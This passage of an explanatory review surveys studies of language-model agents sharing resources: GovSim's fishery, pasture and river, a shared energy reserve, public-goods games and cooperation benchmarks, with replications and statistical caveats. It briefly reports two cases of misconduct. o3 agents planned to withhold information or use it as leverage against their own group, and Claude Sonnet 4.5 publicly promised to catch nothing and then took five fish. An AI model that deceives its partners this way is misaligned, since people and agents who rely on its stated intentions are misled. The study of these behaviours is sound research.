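Claude-3 Opus does not fit this explanation well. It sustained the pasture in four of five runs and the fishery in three, but used up the river's clean water in the first month of all five runs. With so few runs, the difference between the pasture and the fishery is too small to need explaining, but the river result does need an explanation. Since the payoffs were identical across the scenarios, the model has no general disposition to conserve that a single scenario could measure. The differences between scenarios suggest that the models' understanding of the situation played a part, and Piatti and colleagues tested that separately with reasoning questions.

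### Two successes in 45, or 54%?

People who cite GovSim give different figures for its main result because the paper changed between versions. An earlier version tested fifteen models in three scenarios and reported success in only 2 of the 45 model-scenario pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery. A pair counted as a success only if all five runs lasted the full twelve months.

The final abstract reports instead that the highest survival rate was below 54%, which is GPT-4o's average over the three scenarios, (100 + 20 + 40)/3 = 53.3%. No model had become better at conserving in the meantime. The three separate rates are more informative than either summary, because the stricter count leaves out the four pasture runs that Claude-3 Opus sustained, and the average obscures that GPT-4o sustained the fishery in every run but the pasture in only 20%.

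The first version, from spring 2024, covered only the fishery and a partly different set of fifteen models, and concluded that two of them had reached a sustainable outcome. It also lists "GPT-4" as lasting all twelve months and earning 108.8 tons per agent, but later versions give the same figures for GPT-4-turbo. The original GPT-4 lasted 5.2 months on average in the fishery, and four of its five runs collapsed. Older summaries in which GPT-4 sustains the fishery are therefore about GPT-4-turbo.

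### How much weight the numbers can bear

Eight of GPT-4o's fifteen runs survived, as did seven of Claude-3 Opus's and six of GPT-4-turbo's. These differences are so small that the order of the three models could easily be luck. Even if GPT-4o's runs were independent, its result would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere between about 27% and 79%. But the gap between eight surviving runs and none is much too large to be luck.

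The runs were probably not independent. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, with small differences caused by the hardware and the companies' online services. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, had an equality of 67.6% in the fishery, with no variation between its five runs. It seems to have played the same first month each time, so for models like this one, five runs provide little more evidence than one.

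Cost limited the number of runs. In April 2024, Piatti and colleagues estimated that a full twelve-month run would cost 30 cents with Claude-3 Haiku, $11 with GPT-4-turbo and $20 with Claude-3 Opus. Fifteen full runs with Opus would cost $300, not counting variations on the basic design.

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery with three runs per setup and again found that large models could sustain it while smaller ones failed without help. Their replication covers only the scenario in which the models had done best, so it doesn't show whether the failures in the pasture and at the river would recur. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, another replication from 2025, largely reproduced the original results, including the claim that larger models do better.

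Self-play, in which all the agents are copies of one model, also limits what the results show. The total catch from a full lake is five times what the model tends to take. A model that tends to take 20 tons destroys the stock in a month, while one that tends to take 10 preserves it without any agent having to persuade or restrain another. Self-play, like the Melting Pot tests in which every agent has the same policy, doesn't show how the model would fare among greedier or more careful neighbours. An agent that knew the others were copies might also reason that they would choose as it did, but the prompt describes them only as four other fishermen.

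The regrowth rule is unusually simple, and the agents know it exactly. Even a lake with 10 tons left recovers within four months if nobody fishes. Bad seasons never reduce the stock, and the mayor always reports the catches correctly. Real fishers have to estimate the stock and its growth, and they can blame a poor year on the weather. The simulation leaves out most of what makes fisheries hard to manage, so a model that exhausts the lake has failed under forgiving conditions, and preserving it doesn't show that a model could manage a real fishery.

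Researchers have kept the rule partly because it makes experiments easy to compare. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used it with eight newer models. In the standard fishery, with no laws or other governance, 72.5% of the runs lasted twelve rounds with at least one agent still fishing. The corresponding figure for the 2024 fishery, across all sixteen models, is 20% (16 of 80 runs). An important difference is that Rehm's agents each needed seven units a round, and those who could not cover a shortfall from savings dropped out for good, which left fewer agents to feed from the same lake. Only 52.5% of Rehm's runs lasted to the end without anyone starving.

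## Did the language models fail to reason or fail to coordinate?

When five language models empty a lake in the first month, it may be because none of them worked out what five large catches would do to the stock. Or they may have understood this and still put their own present need first. The remedy depends on the cause. Models that can't foresee the damage need better information or reasoning, while models that foresee it and overfish anyway need a reason to hold back, such as a quota or a fine.

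A third possibility is that an agent takes all it can because it expects the others to do the same. As in the five-user lake, this can happen even when the agent is patient and understands the regrowth rule perfectly. Any mistake it makes is about what the others will do. GovSim's agents choose their first catch before any discussion, so they have little basis for predicting what the others will take.

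Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models on a shared energy reserve, and describe agents that protect their present supply in ways that reduce their later supply.

### Four tests of skill

To find out what the models understood, Piatti and colleagues tested them outside the simulation. They wrote four kinds of question for each scenario and asked each kind 150 times with different numbers. The models read the usual rules and the current stock, which varied from 10 to 100 units. For the fishery, the questions were:

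- **Dynamics:** If each fisher catches a given amount, how many tons will there be next month?
- **Sustainable action:** How many tons would you catch this month? Any catch within the sustainable limit counts as correct.
- **Threshold, with an assumption:** If everyone catches the same amount, what is the most each fisher can catch without shrinking the stock?
- **Threshold, without the assumption:** What is the most each fisher can catch without shrinking the stock? Here the model has to form its own view of what the others will catch.

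If the lake holds 60 tons and five fishers each take 4, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. Each fisher could take up to 6 tons without shrinking the stock.

The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the tests with how long its groups survived in the simulation, averaging both over the three scenarios. Models that did better on the tests also sustained the resource for longer. For each test, the researchers fitted a straight line and reported R², the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for. R² was 0.69 for dynamics, 0.92 for sustainable action, 0.76 for the threshold with the assumption and 0.82 without it.

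No model chose a sustainable harvest more than 30% of the time, averaged over the scenarios. The best score in the fishery scenario was 66%. The models answered without discussion, but the rules still described four other fishers, so this did not test how a model would manage a lake alone.

The 30% figure also understates how well the models preserved a full lake. If all five agents always caught 10 tons, a 100-ton lake would stay full indefinitely. But a model that always chose 10 tons would fail every test problem except those with exactly 100 tons, because the limit at 90 tons is 9. GPT-4o preserved the fishery in all five runs but chose a sustainable catch in only 53% of the fishery problems.

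### Why the correlation cannot settle the cause

The sustainable-action test has the strongest correlation with survival, 0.92, but this correlation is also the least informative. The test repeats the question that agents answer in the first month of the simulation, with other stock sizes added. In the fishery, that first answer often determines the outcome. Curvo and colleagues found that groups typically failed when their first harvest exceeded 70% of the stock, and lasted all twelve months when it was below 50%. The test therefore predicts survival largely because it measures the same behaviour, and it doesn't explain why a model chooses a large catch.

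The other tests measure something separate from the harvest, but models differ in many ways. A larger model may be better at arithmetic and also more closely follow the instruction to think about long-run income. Its training may have included more text about overfishing or made it more cautious. Any of these other differences could lengthen survival, and the arithmetic score would rise with them even if arithmetic had no effect on survival.

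The slopes of the fitted lines also depend heavily on five of the sixteen models, because the other eleven lasted less than two months on average. Two rows of the published fishery scores are labeled GPT-4, one with 66% on sustainable action and the other with 16%. One is presumably GPT-4-turbo, which never let the fishery collapse, while the original GPT-4 usually did. How well the test predicts survival in the fishery therefore depends on which score belongs to which model.

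Comparing one model's scores across tests is more revealing than comparing models with each other:

| Model and scenario | Threshold, with assumption | Threshold, without assumption | Sustainable action | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 100% | 76% | 4% | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 97% | 65% | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3-70B, river | 97% | 97% | 3% | 0 of 5 |
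| Claude-3 Opus, fishery | 98% | 71% | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| Claude-3 Opus, pasture | 100% | 94% | 13% | 4 of 5 |
| Claude-3 Opus, river | 100% | 99% | 10% | 0 of 5 |

Meta's Llama-3-70B could nearly always calculate the limit when told that everyone would harvest equally, but it almost never stayed within that limit. Its groups used up every resource in the first month. Claude-3 Opus calculated the river's limit almost perfectly, yet none of its river runs survived. The models can't have failed because they were unable to do the sum.

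The threshold questions ask the model to calculate the limit, whereas in the simulation it only has to say how much it would catch. A model that can calculate the limit might therefore not do so in the simulation. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the limit, Llama-3-70B preserved the fishery and the river in every run, though it still lost the pasture in the first month. The sentence added no reward for restraint, so the improvement suggests that the agents had failed to consider the limit. But they may also have taken the sentence as a hint to hold back, or as a sign that the others would.

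The dynamics scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3-70B got only 16% in the fishery, although it made no mistakes calculating the threshold there. In the river version, the published question asks how polluted the water will be, but the published scoring formula gives the share that is still clean, so low scores there may partly reflect the wording.

### Harvesting without rivals

A model that is the only user of a resource doesn't have to guard against overharvesting by others and can't take advantage of their restraint. If it still overharvests, the cause must be poor foresight, impatience or some kind of habit.

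In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a renewable food supply of up to 20 units. Each model harvested alone for 100 steps, in ten separate runs. The model could see all its earlier harvests and rewards, and it lost points if its harvests fluctuated too much. The supply grew faster when the model left more of it, and it always grew back by at least one unit, so it could never collapse completely.

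Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and slow the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the supply fill up and then took too little. Near the end of one run, it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the supply was at its maximum. It could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the supply, given the regrowth rule. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model was imitating its own earlier actions instead of responding to the current stock.

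Neither model had a rival, so a failure to coordinate can't explain these results. They show that language models can mismanage a resource on their own. But the evidence covers only two older models, and the researchers described patterns in the runs without reporting overall scores.

People make similar mistakes. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* describes an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing industry, each had exclusive rights to their own copy of a simulated fish stock. On average, they built 60% more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. The study suggests that they misjudged how their decisions would affect the stock. A depleted commons therefore doesn't prove that its users were competing, even when they are experienced people.

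### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied agents that had rivals but could not talk to them. In each group, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) played households that generate some of their own electricity.

Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store the surplus in its own battery or contribute some to a shared reserve. At night it can curtail up to 3 kWh of demand by switching off appliances it can do without. It then draws on its battery and may ask the reserve for more. If the four households ask for more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. Before any curtailment, a household that stores all its surplus is 2.75 kWh short each night, so the group is 11 kWh short if all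 four do this.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Its regrowth is logistic, which means that it is fastest at half capacity and falls to zero when the reserve is either full or empty. With stock S, capacity K and growth rate r, the daily regrowth is

r × S × (1 − S/K)

At half capacity, this is rK/4. An empty reserve stays empty unless the households contribute to it. Heavy use also gradually reduces the capacity, especially if the households drain the reserve below 30% of capacity.

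The researchers changed only the growth rate. They describe each condition by the ratio of the group's 11 kWh shortfall to the reserve's fastest possible regrowth. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can regrow by up to 13.75 kWh a day, more than the shortfall. The maximum is 11 kWh at a ratio of 1.0, 10 kWh at 1.1 and about 9.17 kWh at 1.2.

Even at 1.2, the group could have kept the reserve half full by curtailing about 1.83 kWh a night. That is less than half a kWh per household, and each household could curtail 3 kWh.

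The agents were instructed to maintain their own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. They learned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but nobody told them to preserve it. Each run had 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this. Each model played ten runs per condition.

The main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty throughout.

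| Users | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated selfish users, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated selfish users, δ = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Calculated selfish users, δ = 0.94 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

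All three models kept the reserve healthy up to a ratio of 1.0 and depleted it beyond that. At 1.2, they effectively emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs with the low reasoning setting. On average, the reserve first ran out in round 14 with Grok-4.3, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT-5.4-mini. More than 90% of the electricity the households had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run.

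At ratios up to 1.0, regrowth could cover the whole shortfall, so the households could take everything they needed without draining the reserve. These results are therefore not evidence of restraint, but they serve as a control because they show that the instructions alone did not make the agents empty the reserve.

### Would selfish users have done the same?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks from the same equations to find out whether the agents could have avoided the loss. Both count a kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh curtailed as a loss of 0.5, and both discount later losses by a factor δ per round.

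For the first benchmark, a planner chose one policy for all four households to minimise the group's total loss. The planner kept the reserve at or above half capacity in all four conditions, so the agents could have avoided depleting it.

The other benchmark consists of four selfish users, each minimising only its own loss. The researchers started with a few candidate policies and added better ones until their search found no change that would benefit a user by more than a small margin. The result approximates a Nash equilibrium. At δ = 0.90 these users drained the reserve at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, but at δ = 0.94 and above they preserved it.

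Self-interest alone doesn't explain the loss, because selfish users who were patient enough would have kept the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. In both scarce conditions, GPT-5.4-mini's gaps fall between those of selfish users with δ = 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's fall between those at 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok-4.3's are close to those at 0.90.

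The benchmark is limited because its users choose fixed fractions for contributing, curtailing and requesting, and can't change them later. Once the reserve is empty, a user that never curtails must buy its whole shortfall from the grid, whereas a language model could start curtailing then and lose only half as much. This probably makes preserving the reserve more attractive to the benchmark's users than it would be to more flexible ones. The search may also have missed other equilibria. In the five-user lake, everyone grabbing is a stable outcome however patient the users are, and the energy calculation does not rule out a similar one.

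### Impatience or a simple habit?

An agent can produce the same trajectory as an impatient optimiser without weighing the future at all. Suppose each household stores all its surplus and asks the reserve for whatever it still lacks, however much the reserve holds. On the first night, the charge already in the batteries covers most of the shortfall. After that, the group requests 11 kWh every night.

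With this rule, the published equations give reserve gaps of about 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, where the reserve runs out in round 14. Grok-4.3's results are almost identical. Its average request over the first twelve rounds also matches, at 1.11 times the fastest regrowth. The calculated users with δ = 0.90 have nearly the same gaps, so their similarity to Grok-4.3 may mean only that both asked for their full shortfall. We can't tell from it whether Grok-4.3 considered later rounds and gave them little weight, or never considered them.

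Another test helps to separate habit from impatience. The researchers raised the growth rate to 0.90 and the group's shortfall to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Selfish users with δ = 0.90 would have held back much more in this condition, with a gap of only 0.193. The gaps were 0.630 for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok-4.3. Always requesting the full shortfall gives a gap of about 0.72.

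GPT-5.4-mini therefore looks like a selfish user with a discount factor δ above 0.91 in the main experiment and below 0.90 in this one. If it had consistently weighed present against future supply, one discount factor should have fitted both. It seems more likely that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini mainly responded to each night's need and held back a little, without working out how much restraint the reserve required. Grok-4.3's behavior fits either explanation, because a sufficiently impatient user would also take its full shortfall every time.

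The agents may also have misunderstood the reserve. Their instructions described "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true between half full and full, but below half capacity the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties. The instructions left this out, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that a nearly empty reserve refills fastest. Each agent saw the expected inflow for the current round but no record of earlier rounds, so it could not see the inflow decline.

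The length of the run is also unknown, and an agent that cared fully about the future but expected a short run would make the same choices as an impatient one. In the benchmark calculation, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the run will end after each round, or an expected length of ten rounds.

Over the 24 rounds played, draining the reserve may not have been a mistake for every model. Keeping it half full at a ratio of 1.2 would have required curtailing about 44 kWh, a loss of 22 under the benchmark's scoring. Gemini's groups bought 39.7 kWh from the grid and Grok-4.3's bought 28.4, so both lost more than they would have by preserving the reserve. GPT-5.4-mini's groups bought only 16.8 kWh and may have come out about even, depending on how much they also curtailed. The case for preserving the reserve is much stronger if the households still need it after round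 24.

### More time to think

If the agents failed because they had not thought through the consequences, more reasoning before each decision should help. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the 1.2-ratio condition with the models set to a higher reasoning effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok-4.3's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be chance. Even with higher effort, the average reserve fell below half capacity in all three groups.

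Gemini had the same instructions and incentives as before, so the improvement suggests that much of its earlier failure came from too little reasoning. The other two results are ambiguous. More reasoning can't correct a false belief about the inflow if the agent has no evidence against it. It also won't help if the agent pursues the wrong goal, such as covering tonight's demand, or concludes that the others will drain the reserve anyway.

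Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that limited planning, partial understanding of the regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern, and that their experiment cannot tell them apart. When they call the result a coordination failure, they mean that separate choices led to a harmful outcome the group could have avoided, a definition that covers all three causes.

### How to separate the explanations

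An experiment without a shared stock to deplete suggests a way to answer this question. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied ten copies of a model that needed information from each other to complete tasks. Sharing information took nothing away from the sender, and the agents' instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue, so they had no selfish reason to withhold it.

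The agents could fail because they did not ask for the right information or did not send it when others asked. Yadav and colleagues separated these two causes by automating one side of the exchange. When software answered every request, a group's success depended only on how well the agents asked for information and completed the tasks. When software made the requests, success depended on whether the agents would share.

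Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 16.9% as many tasks as a perfect group. This rose to 94.9% when software answered the agents' requests, but was only 15.2% when software made the requests and the agents had to answer. The model could do the tasks but did not share what the others needed. In 39.3% of its recorded thoughts, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. A small payment for sharing nearly tripled its output. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, scoring 86.4% when it only had to share and 25.6% when it only had to ask and complete tasks.

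The method is imperfect. Groups of o3-mini agents scored 50.4% when they did everything themselves but only 17.2% when the software made their requests for them. Taking work away from the agents should not have lowered their output, so the automatic requests must have changed their behaviour in some other way. In the original setting, the o3-mini agents sent as much information as 94.6% of the requests called for, which makes it hard to describe them as unwilling to share.

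Researchers could apply the same idea to the five-user lake. Three changes would separate four possible causes:

| Change to the lake | Poor foresight | Little concern for later months | Temptation to gain at others' expense | Expecting others to overfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent sets the total catch every month, and the software divides it equally | Overfishes | Overfishes | Holds back | Holds back |
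| Each agent sees how every possible total catch would affect the stock over the coming year | Holds back | Overfishes | Overfishes | Overfishes |
| The other four users are programs that hold back and share any repair equally, and the agent knows this | Overfishes | Overfishes | Overfishes | Holds back |

Each cause produces a different column of results. For the second change, the researchers would have to give the agents the forecast without recommending a catch, since the advice itself might encourage restraint. They would also need to tell the agents that the lake will remain in use for many years. Otherwise, the agents might overfish because they expect the run to end soon.

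An agent may have several of these problems at once. If it still overfishes when it controls the whole lake and can see the forecast, neither rivals nor poor foresight can be the only cause. If it holds back only with both changes, it needed help with the calculation and protection from the other users.

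## Do newer and stronger language models conserve better?

If language models emptied GovSim's lake in 2024 because they failed to think ahead, models that reason better should leave more fish in it. Three replications of GovSim mostly support this prediction. But in a different game, where players pay into a common fund, several models trained to reason gave less than older models did. The two findings may be compatible, because saving the lake benefits the fishers themselves, while giving to the fund doesn't benefit the giver.

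### Three replications of the fishery

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the most powerful models could sustain a resource. Curvo and colleagues tested newer models in the fishery. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight Chinese model, sustained the fishery for twelve months in every run and caught 99.5% of the maximum sustainable catch. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month, with each of the five copies catching 20 tons. Two small Qwen2.5 models also failed almost at once.

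The models carried over from the original study passed or failed as before, but some of the replication's figures can't be right. It reports average catches of 26 to 33 tons per agent for several models that lasted only one month, when five agents sharing a 100-ton lake can average at most 20 tons each.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained to work through a problem before answering: Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's output). These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but needed more computation.

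Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that small models could also conserve the resource. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached a sustainable equilibrium, while in the original study Qwen-110B, about eight times as large, had preserved the resource in only 3 of 15 runs. Silverio and colleagues conclude that better model design and training have narrowed the gap between small and large models.

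A model therefore does not strictly need to be large to conserve well. How much reasoning contributed is harder to determine, because the distilled model was also newer than the models in the original study and had learned from a much larger model's worked answers.

### One careless fisher among careful ones

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one lake to see whether a strong model could restrain a weak one.

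| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |

In one conversation, after GPT-4o-mini had caught 20 tons in the first month, a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out the danger and proposed 10 tons each. GPT-4o-mini agreed. It cut its catch after such talks, so it could follow a sensible limit that it had not worked out for itself. But when the group included three or more copies of GPT-4o-mini, the first harvest had usually destroyed the stock before the agents could talk.

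The result for GPT-4-turbo is more surprising, because its own groups had harvested perfectly. Suppose the careless agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, so the limit falls to 8 tons each. If everyone then takes 10 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month, about when these groups failed. GPT-4-turbo may have settled on 10 tons as the right catch without adjusting it to the stock. Curvo and colleagues describe the stronger agents as cutting their catches when necessary, but that description fits the DeepSeek-V3 groups better than the GPT-4-turbo ones.

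### Other words for the same problem

Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery prompts into Japanese, on the theory that text from a culture that values group harmony might make the models more cooperative. Survival times hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven and GPT-4o-mini one. But DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 to 86 tons per agent, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87. Curvo and colleagues found no significant difference in behaviour, but they give no measure of how much the Japanese runs varied.

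Changing the scenario's story made far more difference. In a version meant to mirror the fishery's mathematics, agents share a house where trash builds up, and removing it takes time and effort. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable in every run, but only three of the same eleven had sustained the fishery. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, which had both emptied the lake, managed the trash successfully.

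Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as an explanation. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, as people do for household chores. A simpler possibility is that a model tends to name large numbers. It would then ruin the lake, where the number is a catch, but clean the house, where it is an amount of trash to remove. In that case, both results would be weak evidence of how cooperative the model is.

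### Eight newer models in the lake

Rehm's 2026 fishery, where each agent needs seven units a round to stay in the game, covers a wider range of newer models. Each model played five runs without the power to make laws.

| Model | Runs that reached round 12 | Runs in which nobody starved either | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 12.0 |
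| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

Most of these models did much better than most of the 2024 models, but some newer models still failed to conserve the fishery. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lost the lake in every run, lasting only a round or two longer than Claude-3 Haiku, which had emptied the original fishery in the first month. Larger models were not reliably better either. Sonnet did better than the smaller Haiku, but Mistral Small kept everyone fed in three runs and Mistral Large in none.

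GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record but an efficiency of exactly 70%, which is what five agents get if each takes its subsistence level of seven units every round. The group took 35 units a round when it could safely have taken 50. The subsistence level in the prompt may have given the model a convenient number to settle on, and the original lake scenario had no such number.

The newer models also failed in a different way, in that their individual catches were moderate but together still too large. GovSim counts a catch as over-usage only if it exceeds the whole group's limit. Rehm found that such catches made up at most 1.08% of the total, too few to tell the groups apart.

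### Reasoning models and the common fund

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to give rather than how much to take. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, each copy received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, regardless of how much each had given.

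If all seven agents are in one group, each token given to the fund becomes 1.6 tokens, of which the giver gets back about 0.23. The group as a whole gains 0.6 tokens, but the giver loses about 0.77. Free-riding therefore earns an agent the most in a single round, whatever the others do.

Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, each with its own fund. Only one group let members reward or punish each other, and it gave each member 20 more tokens to keep or spend on doing so. Each token spent gave another member one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If nobody in this group spent tokens on rewards or punishments, each member ended a round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

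The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not build reputations. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal. The table shows how much the agents gave on average, how often they gave five tokens or fewer, and how often they joined the group with sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
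| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The top four are conventional models, and the o1 and o3 models are OpenAI's early reasoning models. Every reasoning model gave less on average than every conventional one. People in the experiment that inspired the design gave 18.3 tokens. Groups of o1-mini became less cooperative over time, and they often explained that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's settings and wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the difference between the two models largely remained. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation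 Infrastructure* cites this study to argue that too little reasoning is not the only cause of failures to cooperate.

The results don't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from low to medium to high, although free-riding was most common at high effort. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in ways other than their reasoning.

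GPT-4o-mini never free-rode in this game, yet it emptied the lake in a month. Llama-3.3-70B gave the most, while the older Llama-3-70B usually destroyed every resource in GovSim. These models can't have a general disposition to cooperate that shows up in both games. Some of their generosity may have been a mistake. In one explanation, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. Contributing does raise the project's earnings, but it raises the contributor's payoff only if other members reward it or give more in response, so a model that calculated correctly would have one less reason to contribute.

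### A hypothesis that fits both games

Better reasoning may help a model get more of whatever its instructions and the payoffs favor. GovSim's agents aim for long-run income, so a model that foresees the collapse has a reason to take less. In the public-goods game, however, a model that works out the return on contributing its tokens has a reason to keep them.

An agent can still gain by taking a little extra from the lake, so the hypothesis predicts that strong models will avoid destroying the lake, but not that each will keep to a fair share. An example in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) fits this prediction well. In a three-agent fishery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 publicly announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish, reasoning that the total would stay within the nine-fish threshold.

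*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest check, although none of its games has a stock that can run out. The researchers told six model configurations to maximise their own points in one-shot social dilemmas. They cite earlier findings that stronger reasoners cooperate less, but in their own tests the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in about 80% of the public-goods games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that reasoning first made little difference because developers now train all models on written-out reasoning, including those that answer directly.

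GPT-4o never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita's game, which was repeated, allowed sanctions and gave the agents no goal. The rules and instructions can therefore matter as much as the model.

When Tewolde and colleagues changed the games so that cooperating could benefit an agent, the newer models mostly did better than GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged 0.50 in repeated games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.59 and 0.65. These results fit the hypothesis, but the scale measures an agent's own payoff, which the agent can also raise by exploiting others. In some of the games that relied on reputation, GPT-4o also scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash.

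Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models to write both selfish strategies and strategies that served the group, for both kinds of game. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. In the common-pool game, a player takes either its full share of the stock or half of it, and if everyone takes a full share, nothing is left.

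If self-interest favours restraint more in a commons than in a public-goods game, the selfish programs should cooperate more in the commons. Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish programs cooperated 28% of the time in the commons and 8% in the public-goods game, and GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated 15% of the time in the commons and 9% in the other game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's cooperated slightly less in the commons, at 12% against 14%. These rates average over every possible history of the other players' moves, including many that would never occur in practice, so they are only weak evidence.

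Group size mattered much more. Willis and colleagues simulated users who switched to whichever model and instruction earned more. In groups of four, the total payoff ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible to the best in the common-pool game, and 65% of the way in the public-goods game. In groups of 64, the figures were 15% and 4%. As with the lake, each harvester has less reason to hold back in a larger group, so better reasoning is less likely to save the resource.

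Experiments that change only the amount of reasoning give less consistent results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that more reasoning effort greatly helped one of three models in the energy reserve and made no clear difference to the other two. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in repeated games with and without reasoning. In Rehm's harshest fishery, where the lake eventually cannot feed five agents and the agents can pass laws, extended reasoning raised the number of runs without starvation from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. In all 11, the agents had removed members from the group. One model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, got worse, falling from an average of 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

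Newer models seem to respond more to payoffs, as the hypothesis predicts, but it is unclear whether longer reasoning is the cause. A direct test would give the same models the same goal in both games, with reasoning switched on and off.

### The strongest models are mostly missing

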